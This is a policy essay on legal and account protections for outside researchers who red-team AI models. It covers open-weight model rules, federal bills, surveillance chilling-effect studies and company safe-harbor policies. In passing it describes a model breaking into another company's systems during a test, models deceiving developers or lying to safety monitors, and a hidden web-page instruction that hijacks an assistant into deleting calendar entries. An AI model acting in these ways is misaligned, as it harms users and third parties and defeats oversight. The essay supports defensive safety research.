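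In 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models at the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds chosen in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would fund outside researchers' work while collecting evidence, and would try to get them access to some commercial models, whose abilities indicate what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If a model crossed a threshold, the government might require a license, prevent the developer from publishing the weights, or order hosting sites to remove the weights or restrict access to them. Even then, NTIA wanted the government to be able to arrange special access for researchers.

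NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a commercial model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, this gap was about four months in 2026. A government that took six months to collect evidence and agree on a restriction would act two months too late.

The 2024 report grew out of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office. Some of the work continued, including a 2026 test of GLM-5.3 by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the administration's secret framework apparently excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press. Without public thresholds like those NTIA proposed, developers and researchers can't tell what test result would lead the government to act.

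### Should the government ban open-weight models that fail a review?

In the same article, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the government should review open-weight models too, and ban those that fail. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a commercial model that got into another company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same testing.

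Critics often object that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from commercial models through extra training, or copy their abilities into another model. The first part of this reply is weak because a customer who retrains a commercial model usually does so on the company's servers, where the company can notice and close the account. Nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. Still, the objection supports changing the test more than dropping it, since a reviewer could remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them.

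MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers," while others downloaded the model abroad. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that gun control disarms only people who obey the law. He points out that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, and that a US ban could reach all of these. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where most people would not look for it. He wants the United States to cooperate with China to deal with copies abroad.

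MacCarthy is probably right that a ban would reduce casual use, as Civitai's ban on models of real people seems to have done. But Peng's point about researchers still holds, because a skilled attacker would be willing to download a banned model from the dark web and a university would not let its staff do so. Those most likely to lose access would include researchers who study how to detect the model's output or defend against attacks that use it.

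A ban could exempt outside researchers, as NTIA's plan would have allowed, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher. A review without a ban would harm researchers much less, and could even help them if the government published the results, as NTIA recommended. MacCarthy objects that a review has no force unless a developer can fail it.

### Protection in the federal bills

A federal law could settle some of these questions for the whole country. As introduced on July 23, 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, so it could have overridden Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack. In August, disclose.io reviewed that version and found no provision on security research. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reported in December that the new version would not override stronger state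 laws.

The July version of the bill included an exception useful to people who experiment on models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the incidents the bill would treat as critical, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test meant to provoke this. The exception gives developers one less reason to discourage such tests, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run them or a defense if the company objects.

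The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, would require large developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. A developer could pay up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter. A model lying to safety monitors about its abilities would be one of the grounds for emergency action. An outside researcher might be the first to find evidence of such lying, and after June she would have reason to wonder what officials would do with it. The duties and penalties described in *Policy Pulse* would not protect her from losing her account or being sued.

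The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, prefers laws aimed at risks that recent incidents have demonstrated. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that better isolation and monitoring of OpenAI's test could have prevented or limited the break-in at Hugging Face, and that new laws should address such gaps. These laws would regulate how companies run dangerous tests, not what customers may ask a model, so they would give companies less reason to tighten their filters.

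## How strong is the evidence that researchers are deterred?

AI researchers' own accounts make it credible that some hold back from testing models, but don't show how many. The best measurements of a chilling effect come from ordinary internet users, who changed what they read and searched for after learning about government surveillance in 2013. Fear of being watched can clearly reduce lawful activity, but nobody can estimate from those measurements how much AI safety work it has prevented.

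### Wikipedia readers after the 2013 disclosures

On June 6, 2013, the Guardian began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, a program through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from large internet companies. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He used a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media to find 48 matching articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

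Comparing the average before and after June 2013 would be misleading if traffic was already rising or falling. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, using this model:

*views in month t = a + b × t + c × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + d × (months since the disclosures)*

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the original monthly trend, *c* is any sudden jump or drop, and *d* is any change in the trend. A brief scare would make *c* negative, and a lasting one could make *d* negative too.

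The sudden drop was about 995,000 views, roughly a third of May's total. But fighting in Gaza drew huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014, which distorted the trend lines. Without that article, the drop was 24 percent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Penney ran the same analysis on articles that readers had less reason to avoid:

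| Wikipedia articles | Sudden drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without Hamas) | 24% |
| The 30 of these most likely to raise privacy concerns | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security, mostly about agencies | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Much of the drop may therefore have had nothing to do with surveillance. Depending on the comparison, the drop for terrorism articles was 7 to 24 percentage points larger than the drop for other articles. Penney describes the 19 percent drop for security articles as statistically insignificant, although his results list a p-value of 0.010, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. His conclusion is better supported after he corrects for similarity between neighboring months. The drop for security articles shrinks to 7 percent and is no longer significant, while the drop for terrorism articles stays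 at 25 percent.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, praised Penney's care but pointed out that he had counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift was gradual, so it can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month. It is a more serious problem for his claim of a lasting effect, because a slow loss of desktop readers would also produce a falling trend. His comparison with all of English Wikipedia doesn't solve this problem, because those figures included phones. The security articles are a better check, and their trend did not change significantly.

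Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He considers this noteworthy because it was higher than the scores for his other questions about privacy, but it is below the midpoint of 3. The drop probably came from a minority of readers, while most carried on as before.

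### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list, some were personally embarrassing, and others were among the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get someone in trouble with the US government. For terms with high ratings on that measure, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10 percent after the disclosures. Penney cites 5 percent from the same research, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

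Google publishes only an index of each term's share of all searches. The index can fall because people searched more for other things, and nobody outside Google can convert it into a number of abandoned searches.

In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) raised a different objection to a 2014 version of the research. Lumley accepted that the change was small but definite, but noted a similar fall for other sensitive terms. Either something else was responsible, Lumley wrote, "or people are worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn." The 2015 version partly answers this, because in the United States searches fell mainly for terms that might interest the government, while the decline in embarrassing searches came mostly from other countries.

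### Can these results tell us about AI testers?

The NSA had been collecting this data for years before June 2013, but people reacted only when they read about it. Marthews and Tucker stress that they measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, not of surveillance itself. If AI testers behave similarly, one widely reported suspension could deter more of them than a strict filter that few people have heard of.

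Most of the people who changed their searches must have been harmless because, as Lumley points out, the United States presumably has too few terrorists to explain the difference. This makes it plausible that monitoring aimed at attackers also affects people who test AI models for good reasons.

The percentages for Wikipedia readers can't be applied directly to researchers. Someone who skips an article about dirty bombs loses very little, so even a slight worry may be enough to deter them. A researcher who abandons a study loses a publication and perhaps a grant, so she has more reason to persist. But the company knows her name and can close an account she needs, whereas Wikipedia readers had no particular reason to expect punishment. We can't tell which difference matters more.

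Professional writers may be a closer match for researchers, because their work can depend on sensitive material. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, a US writers' organization, 28 percent of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the surveillance disclosures. But members who had censored themselves may have been more likely to respond.

### Security researchers and the fear of lawsuits

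The anti-hacking and copyright laws that apply to AI testers have applied for much longer to security researchers, who look for flaws in ordinary software. In a survey convened by the US government in 2015 and 2016, security researchers answered questions about their fear of legal action. In 2017, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked companies for permission to test their products.

Each of these methods can answer only part of the question. A survey can establish how common fear is among researchers, but some who are afraid go ahead with their work anyway. Asking companies for permission shows what happens when a researcher tries to follow the rules, but not how many researchers give up after a refusal or would have tested the product without asking.

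Both studies came out before the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021 and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. Those changes should have reduced fear of prosecution. But researchers who test a commercial chatbot need the company to keep their accounts open, unlike someone who buys a router and tests it at home. Even an accurate figure from 2016 could therefore overstate fear of prosecution today and miss the fear of losing access.

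The legal scholar Laura Bernescu, whom Penney cites, argued in 2013 that internet users would adapt quickly to changes in how the CFAA applied, so any chilling effect would be temporary. The effect does end if people adapt by learning which tests are safe, but they can also adapt by permanently choosing other subjects, in which case it continues without being visible.

The age-verification study that Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler planned is a rare detailed example of legal worries shaping research. The difficulties they describe in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* came up in discussions with a legal clinic, and they mention no threat from a company.

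Their account also shows why a changed plan is not always a loss. Part of their caution went into protecting participants' personal data, which any good study should do. A survey that asked only whether legal or ethical concerns had changed a project would count that improvement as a chilling effect.

### What AI researchers have reported

The main evidence on whether AI researchers are deterred comes from the 2024 campaign for a safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues held informal discussions but did not count how many participants had delayed, softened or withheld work. They call their sample "imperfect" and skewed, because it left out people who had decided against safety research, lacked access to the companies' models, or had given up for fear of legal liability.

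In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Longpre said that fear is more common among researchers without connections to leading laboratories. Some worry about losing their accounts, and perhaps also about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. Researchers could worry about jobs even at a company that has never suspended anyone, because hiring managers don't have to explain why they reject an applicant. But Longpre was passing on what others had said and gave no numbers.

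There are good reasons to take this testimony seriously. The people giving it do this work, describe particular changes to their plans, and knew of suspensions at four companies. Some may also want to work with those companies, which would give them a reason to keep quiet. But they were campaigning for a remedy, so they had an interest in describing the problem as serious. About 350 researchers signed their open letter, according to Longpre's talk, but signing showed support for protection and doesn't mean that the signer ever abandoned a study.

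In 2024, the US Copyright Office did not find any project that Section 1201 had stopped. This is evidence against the strongest claims that copyright law deters researchers, but much weaker evidence about account suspensions, because the office was examining only that law.

Later endorsements of the campaign's ideas add little to the evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state's government that safe harbors for outside evaluators could make AI companies more transparent. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both that report and the 2024 proposal, so their support is not independent confirmation that researchers are deterred.

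These accounts show that some researchers have been more cautious than they wanted to be, but they don't show how common this is. They would be consistent with a deterrence rate of either 3 percent or 40 percent.

### Jailbreak research keeps appearing

Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 studies, nearly all from 2023, in which outsiders found flaws in released models. Jailbreak studies would be rare if fear had stopped most testing. Some researchers even found ways to remove a model's safeguards through a company's own retraining service without the company detecting it. Several of the people who described the chilling effect in 2024 had written such studies themselves.

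OpenAI's terms prohibited many of the usual testing methods, but this didn't keep researchers away, and the company's models were among the most heavily tested. Researchers wanted to test them because they were powerful, easy to reach through an API and used by millions of people. Enforcement was also often lax.

Most of the testing involved Meta's or OpenAI's models, and much less of it involved Midjourney, which had the most known suspensions, but this doesn't show that suspensions deter researchers. Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, three of the four companies known to have suspended researchers, offered no public API in early 2024. Large automated tests are difficult without one, so researchers may have avoided these companies' models for practical reasons.

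Competition between researchers also discourages caution. Longpre says in his talk that he has heard from academics who want to announce a flaw on Twitter before somebody else does. A researcher in that position worries about being second as well as being banned, and may put the public at risk by publishing before the company has had time to fix the flaw.

The number of published studies doesn't show how much research was deterred, though. Suppose outsiders published 100 jailbreak studies in one year and 300 the next, because many more people had entered the field. If they would have published 400 without the threat of sanctions, deterrence prevented a quarter of the possible studies even though output tripled. These numbers are invented, but AI research is growing rapidly, which makes it easy to mistake growth for a lack of deterrence. Papers continue to appear, which rules out a near-total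 halt, but a substantial loss is still possible.

### When testers choose open-weight models

When a researcher tests an open-weight model such as Llama instead of a commercial one because she fears losing her account, her research has been displaced to another model. The public loses less than if she had abandoned the project, because many people use open-weight models and some of their flaws also exist in commercial models.

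Researchers may choose open-weight models for reasons other than fear. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, studied programs that learn by trial and error how to get past a model's safeguards. In the paper's impact statement, they explained that other people could misuse the methods to get harmful content from models in public use, so they tested only open-weight models "in a controlled research setting." They also left successful jailbreak prompts out of the paper and reported only overall results.

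The researchers mention no fear of suspension or legal action. A Canadian AI Safety Institute research program, funded by Canada's government, paid for their work, and they presented it at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, neither of which suggests they were trying to avoid attention. They call extending the tests to closed commercial models a "critical next step," so they don't regard open-weight models as a full substitute.

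The reasons researchers state are limited evidence of whether they are deterred. A researcher who feared a ban would gain little by admitting it in print, while citing misuse would make her look responsible. But it would be wrong to assume that every other explanation hides fear. Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, and there are good reasons to use a small open-weight model, which is cheap to run and doesn't change in the middle of an experiment.

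Some of the behavior in the 2024 testimony is hard to interpret. A researcher who shares a dangerous prompt with only five colleagues may be afraid of the company, or she may want to keep the prompt from criminals, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. A promise of protection from the company would change her behavior only if she was afraid.

The 2013 studies have a similar gap. Penney could not tell whether readers who avoided a Wikipedia article found the same information elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker found that few people had left Google for more private services. At the end of 2013, the search engine DuckDuckGo had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic. AI testers have a much better alternative, since open-weight models are good enough for many studies. They are therefore probably more likely to switch tools than Google users were, and may be less likely to give up entirely.

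One way to separate fear from other motives is to ask researchers who tested open-weight models which model they would have chosen if every company had guaranteed that they would keep their accounts. Many would still choose an open-weight model because they need to examine its internal workings. The number who named a commercial model would be a rough measure of how many were deterred by fear, although answers to hypothetical questions are often unreliable.

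### Studies that leave no paper

A researcher who abandons a study usually leaves no evidence of it, because she publishes no paper and the company has no record of prompts she never sent. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney quotes, described the resulting dilemma in 2007. If courts believe everyone who claims to have been deterred, anyone can establish a chilling effect just by asserting it, but if courts insist on empirical proof, it "will often be impossible to produce."

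People missing from a survey can bias its results in either direction. Suppose 1,000 researchers have seriously considered testing commercial models and 100 of them gave up out of fear. An advocacy group emails all 1,000 a questionnaire about legal threats. Of the 100 who gave up, 60 reply because they care about the subject, but only 135 of the other 900 do. Of the 195 people who reply, 31 percent report having given up, although the true rate is 10 percent.

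Now suppose a university surveys only people who are currently testing AI models. Of the 100 who gave up, 80 have moved to other subjects, so the survey reaches the other 20 and the 900 who were never deterred. Even if everyone answers truthfully, only about 2 percent report having given up. Both surveys cover the same field in the same year. The numbers are invented, but both mistakes are easy to make. Both could also affect the discussions behind the 2024 proposal, because the people involved cared about the problem and were still doing the work.

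A better study would start with a random sample of research proposals that involved testing commercial models, taken from the records of universities and funders. A year later, the investigator could find out which projects had gone ahead, which had changed and why. She would need to promise confidentiality, since people who are afraid of a company won't want it to read their answers. She should also ask about money, time and lost interest, because researchers abandon projects for many reasons unrelated to monitoring.

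Changes in companies' rules offer another way to test for deterrence. X banned jailbreaking in January 2026, which provides a dividing date like June 2013. Researchers could compare the number of studies that tested Grok before and after that date with the number that tested other chatbots. They would have to wait, because a paper may appear many months after the experiments. They would also have to separate people who used Grok through X from those who used SpaceXSI's app or API, where different terms apply.

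Both methods would underestimate the true figure. A random sample of proposals leaves out independent testers, who may never write one, and ideas that researchers dropped before telling anyone.

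## What would a safe harbor protect, and who has offered one?

A legal safe harbor protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or prosecution, and a technical safe harbor protects their accounts. AI companies have mostly offered the legal kind, and mostly to people who look for security flaws. They have promised less to people who test chatbots for harmful answers. The clearest promise about accounts is in a European code of practice, and it covers only evaluators the companies have selected.

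### The 2024 proposal, clause by clause

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises as model text for companies to adopt. The text covers tests of any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, so a researcher could look for leaked passwords or try to make a chatbot write hate speech.

Under the legal promise, the company would not sue or threaten to sue a researcher who follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would bring no claim under Section 1201, would treat her research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

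Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers. This is weaker than the "will not" of the legal promise. A company can control its lawyers much more easily than it can prevent every false alarm from an automated filter. The company could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would also set up an open appeals process and restore any account it had closed by mistake.

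In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company has opened to testing. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She could not disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it immediately and delete her copies. Longpre and colleagues took these duties from the rules companies already set for security researchers.

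The proposal also addresses who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, even in the protection they gave security researchers. Longpre and colleagues consider ending that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. If a company sued despite its promise, the researcher would have to pay a lawyer and justify her conduct in court, though she might well win.

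A court would be much too slow to settle a dispute over an account, so the proposal involves universities, government bodies and nonprofits. In one version, each organization approves its own researchers and answers for any misuse. The researchers use the model through API keys that the company can trace to their organization. The University of Michigan has played a similar part in research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest a trial through the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers.

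They acknowledge that a company could pick only a few partners and leave out its critics. If universities are responsible for misuse, a cautious university may also turn down the riskiest projects, which can be the most useful. Some of the deterrence would then come from the university instead of the company.

In the other version, the company still controls access but publishes its criteria, answers applicants by a deadline and explains its decisions. Ideally, someone independent would hear appeals from researchers who lose their accounts.

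### A jailbreak study that triggers a ban

Suppose a university researcher plans to send a chatbot 600 jailbreak prompts over two weeks to test whether its safeguards against investment fraud work as well in Swahili as in English. Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which she would first register her name, API key, university, research topic, timeline and the rules she expects to break. The table compares her study under three sets of rules.

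| What happens | No safe harbor | Legal promise only | Both promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks 90 of her prompts | She gets no answer | No change | No change |
| The filter flags her account | The company can close it at once | No change | The company checks her registration first |
| The company closes the account anyway | Any appeal is on the company's terms | No change | An independent reviewer hears her appeal |
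| The company's lawyers object to the jailbreaks | The company can sue | The company has promised not to sue | The company has promised not to sue |
| She wants to publish the flaw | She has no agreed date | She waits, usually 90 days | She waits, usually 90 days |
| The model produces something illegal | Criminal law applies | No change | No change |

If she mainly fears losing an account that her other projects depend on, the legal promise alone does almost nothing for her.

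Under both promises, the company would check whether a researcher belongs to a recognized research institution, whether her prompts fit the topic and dates she registered, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. If she registered a study of fraud and then asked about nerve agents, she would fail the second check. Even if she passes all three, the company may suspend her account if it still has concerns, but it must then give its reasons to her supervisor or university. Longpre and colleagues suggest 30 days as a fair limit for an appeal, so she could still lose a month of work on every project that uses the account.

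These checks would have done little to help the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended. He is one of the proposal's 23 authors and the only one listed without an institution. An independent tester like him would need a recognized group to vouch for him, perhaps EleutherAI, a research nonprofit the authors name as an example.

### The open letter and the companies' response

The proposal appeared with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates eventually signed. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. The first was for a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research. The second was for independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications for access, which would protect people who follow the rules from suspension. "Indemnify" usually means to cover someone's losses, but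 the model text does not promise to pay a researcher's legal bills.

OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported any forbidden output immediately, but it made no explicit legal promise. Longpre and colleagues welcomed both policies as exceptions but found their scope unclear. For instance, it is unclear whether "academic" research includes work by journalists or artists.

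A year after the proposal, Stanford HAI repeated in its policy brief that none of the seven companies studied offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the 2024 comparison, so it doesn't show whether the companies' policies had changed since then.

Policy advisers were more receptive to the idea. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues told California's government that outside evaluators offer a scale, diversity and independence that a company's own staff and contractors can't match. They compared a safe harbor for these evaluators to the protection security testers already have. Their report did not endorse any particular bill, and California's frontier AI law contains no safe harbor.

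### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith AI researchers or report them, even if they bypass its technical safeguards. The company also exempts them from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis." If someone else sues a researcher, the company will confirm on request that she acted in good faith.

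The broad definition of research covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome," including a biased or dangerous answer as well as a security hole. This closes the gap that HackerOne found in the Justice Department's charging policy, at least for lawsuits by the companies that sign up. A researcher may lose the protection if she demands payment for her findings, does unnecessary damage, takes sensitive data, or copies the model to build a competing product.

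HackerOne's wording does not mention account suspension, so it belongs in the "legal promise only" column of the table. The researcher with 600 prompts could still lose her account on the first day. The wording also does not name anyone to settle disputes over good faith. Researchers who are unsure whether a test qualifies should ask the company beforehand, which works well for a single planned experiment but not when a researcher changes her prompts every hour in response to the model's answers.

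Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so researchers can check for it before testing. Johnson named no company that had adopted the wording when it was released, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the wording is for HackerOne's customers, which may limit its reach. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, but OpenAI uses the rival platform Bugcrowd, and Google runs its own program. OpenAI and Google could still write similar promises themselves.

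HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers security research, gives some idea of how quickly companies adopt such wording. HackerOne (2026) describes it as widely adopted since 2022. In May 2026, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 (29 percent) of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account. If the AI version spread at the same rate, most companies on the platform would still lack it in 2029.

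### Why security flaws get more protection than harmful answers

Companies wrote most of their legal promises with security flaws in mind, but a safety flaw, such as worse legal advice for tenants with foreign names, often involves no break-in. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who access a computer "solely" to test or investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability." A researcher who showed that an IBM model discriminates against some loan applicants would struggle to fit that description. If she were collecting data for a dissertation, she might also fail to meet the "solely" condition, which HackerOne's AI wording leaves out.

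Several of OpenAI's policies separate security vulnerabilities from model safety problems. OpenAI's rules for assigning public catalog numbers to vulnerabilities exclude jailbreaks and other model safety problems, which the company wants people to report elsewhere. In March 2026, it opened a public reward program for safety problems, which also excludes general jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The program pays for reports of attacks in which hidden text takes over another person's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways to evade account bans. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix them.

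This boundary has a practical reason. A company can repair a hole in its login system and close the report, but blocking one jailbreak phrase may leave many close variants that still work. If OpenAI paid for every rude answer, its staff would have less time for reports about stolen data.

But the boundary also excludes some serious problems, such as bias in legal advice, which may have no single fix. An attack on an AI agent has to succeed at least half the time to qualify for a reward, but hidden text that worked on only one assistant in ten would still hijack about 1,000 of 10,000 assistants that read it.

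OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in selected areas. According to OpenAI's description, it runs a program for jailbreaks that get biological weapons information out of its models, but participants have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. They get clear permission to do some of the most sensitive testing but give up part of their freedom to tell the public what they find.

A safe harbor is separate from a reward program, so a company can decline to pay for a jailbreak and still promise not to sue over it. But if the promise covers only tests that the reward program accepts, a jailbreak outside the program has no protection either. Researchers have to read several documents to find out whether a promise is limited in this way. OpenAI's general disclosure page, for example, welcomes hackers who act in good faith but leaves the detailed rules to its separate bug bounty pages.

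Anthropic's disclosure policy, which Johnson quotes, allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability may exist. This limit suits safety research badly, though it is sensible for someone who has found a way into a customer database, where retrieving one record proves the vulnerability. One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but researchers need hundreds of attempts to measure how often it fails, and on a strict reading nearly all of those attempts exceed the minimum. Anthropic also asks researchers to notify it before they tell anyone else, and supports their right to publish once both sides have coordinated the timing. Since the summer, it has invited reports of one kind of safety flaw, hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5.

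Google makes a similar distinction. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's reward program defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three. Reports that a model produced forbidden content go to other channels. The survey also found a route to public disclosure for flaws reported on OpenAI's security form, but none for problems reported on its form for harmful content.

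*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies partly on whether they disclose their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. A company could earn the point by disclosing that it will sue them, so this criterion measures openness more than protection.

### Europe's promise not to retaliate

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the 2024 proposal. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

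The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Closing an evaluator's account because the company disliked her results would break that promise.

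The evaluator's duties resemble those in the 2024 proposal. She may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use her findings as a threat. She must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), which is about half the usual 90 days.

But the promise covers few people. Companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish, and the access is for studying systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Someone who tests a chatbot for bias through her own account isn't covered. There are also exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

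Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mostly about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### Would attackers pose as researchers?

Supporters of safe harbors usually say that protection should depend on a person's conduct rather than their job title, since a fraudster about to lose her account could claim she was doing research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rejects blanket immunity and recommends that protection depend on disclosing responsibly, not taking or misusing sensitive information, and obeying other laws. Someone who used a jailbreak to rob people would not meet these conditions.

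This reply works well for the legal promise. A judge or a company lawyer can look back at what the person did, and a criminal who hides her identity was probably not worried about a lawsuit anyway. The objection is stronger against the technical promise, because the company has to decide what to do with an account before it knows what the user will end up doing.

Registration helps red teamers keep working, but it can also give attackers more time. The invented company has 1,000 attackers and 500 red teamers, and its filter flags 90 percent of the attackers and 60 percent of the red teamers. If 450 red teamers register, 20 attackers might also get through by inventing projects or stealing a university's API key. If the company then reviews registered accounts for a week before closing any, 270 flagged red teamers keep working and 18 flagged attackers get an extra week. That trade-off may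 be worthwhile when the subject is spam. When the subject is biological weapons, a company could reasonably suspend flagged accounts during the review to avoid giving even one attacker the extra week.

Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of a well-designed safe harbor outweigh any added misuse. They concede that others may disagree and that the question needs more empirical study.

### What a company's promise can't cover

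A company can't bind a prosecutor, but if it had publicly authorized a test, a prosecutor in a CFAA case would find it hard to argue that the tester lacked permission. The Justice Department's charging policy gives security researchers some further protection. Neither the authorization nor the policy would help someone whose test produced illegal images.

A more common complication is that a test can affect other companies' systems. Suppose a tester hides an instruction on a web page to see whether an AI assistant will follow it and delete entries from a calendar that another company runs. The assistant's developer can authorize the attack on the assistant but not the changes to the calendar. HackerOne's wording states that it does not bind third parties. OpenAI requires people who test its agents' connections to outside tools to follow the tool operators' terms, which may forbid the test.

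The safe harbor for GitHub's own bug bounty partly addresses this problem. Before GitHub shares details of a report with another affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets the other company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It reveals her name only with her written permission. An AI company could do the same when a flaw in its model also affects a business customer. But this protects the researcher only after she has reported the flaw, so the calendar company can still sue if it notices the deletions before then.

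Only a legislature can make a safe harbor binding on everyone. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has asked Congress to add one for research on generative AI to a bill on access to online platforms. *Frontier AI Auditing* also favors legislation, but points out that companies could provide much of the protection by contract without waiting for a law.

### Promises that companies can take back

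Voluntary promises have a poor record in this area. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the pledge. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accused companies of "moving the goalposts" on their safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those commitments were not safe harbors, but companies can rewrite a safe harbor in the same way.

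The timing matters most to a researcher in the middle of a study. HackerOne's wording protects research that someone reports "while this program is active." Read literally, it would not protect a tester who finished on Monday and reported on Friday if the company closed its program on Wednesday. Interruptions are common. Of the 590 programs that pwnkit counted, 135 had paused submissions. A company could remove this worry by adding a sentence that promises any change will apply only to tests that begin after it.

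A safe harbor is useful even if the company might later withdraw it. A researcher who saved a copy of the terms could show a court that the company had called her testing authorized at the time. Researchers, journalists and customers can also see when a company withdraws a published safe harbor, whereas a company that never offered one can become stricter without anyone noticing.

### Publishing a flaw without spreading it

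If safe harbors lead to more jailbreak studies, they may also lead to more published jailbreaks. Supporters reply that researchers must report a flaw first and keep it confidential while the company works on a fix. Disclosure without a safe harbor is often worse. According to Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey, many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Clear rules would give people who find jailbreaks a reason to go to the company first.

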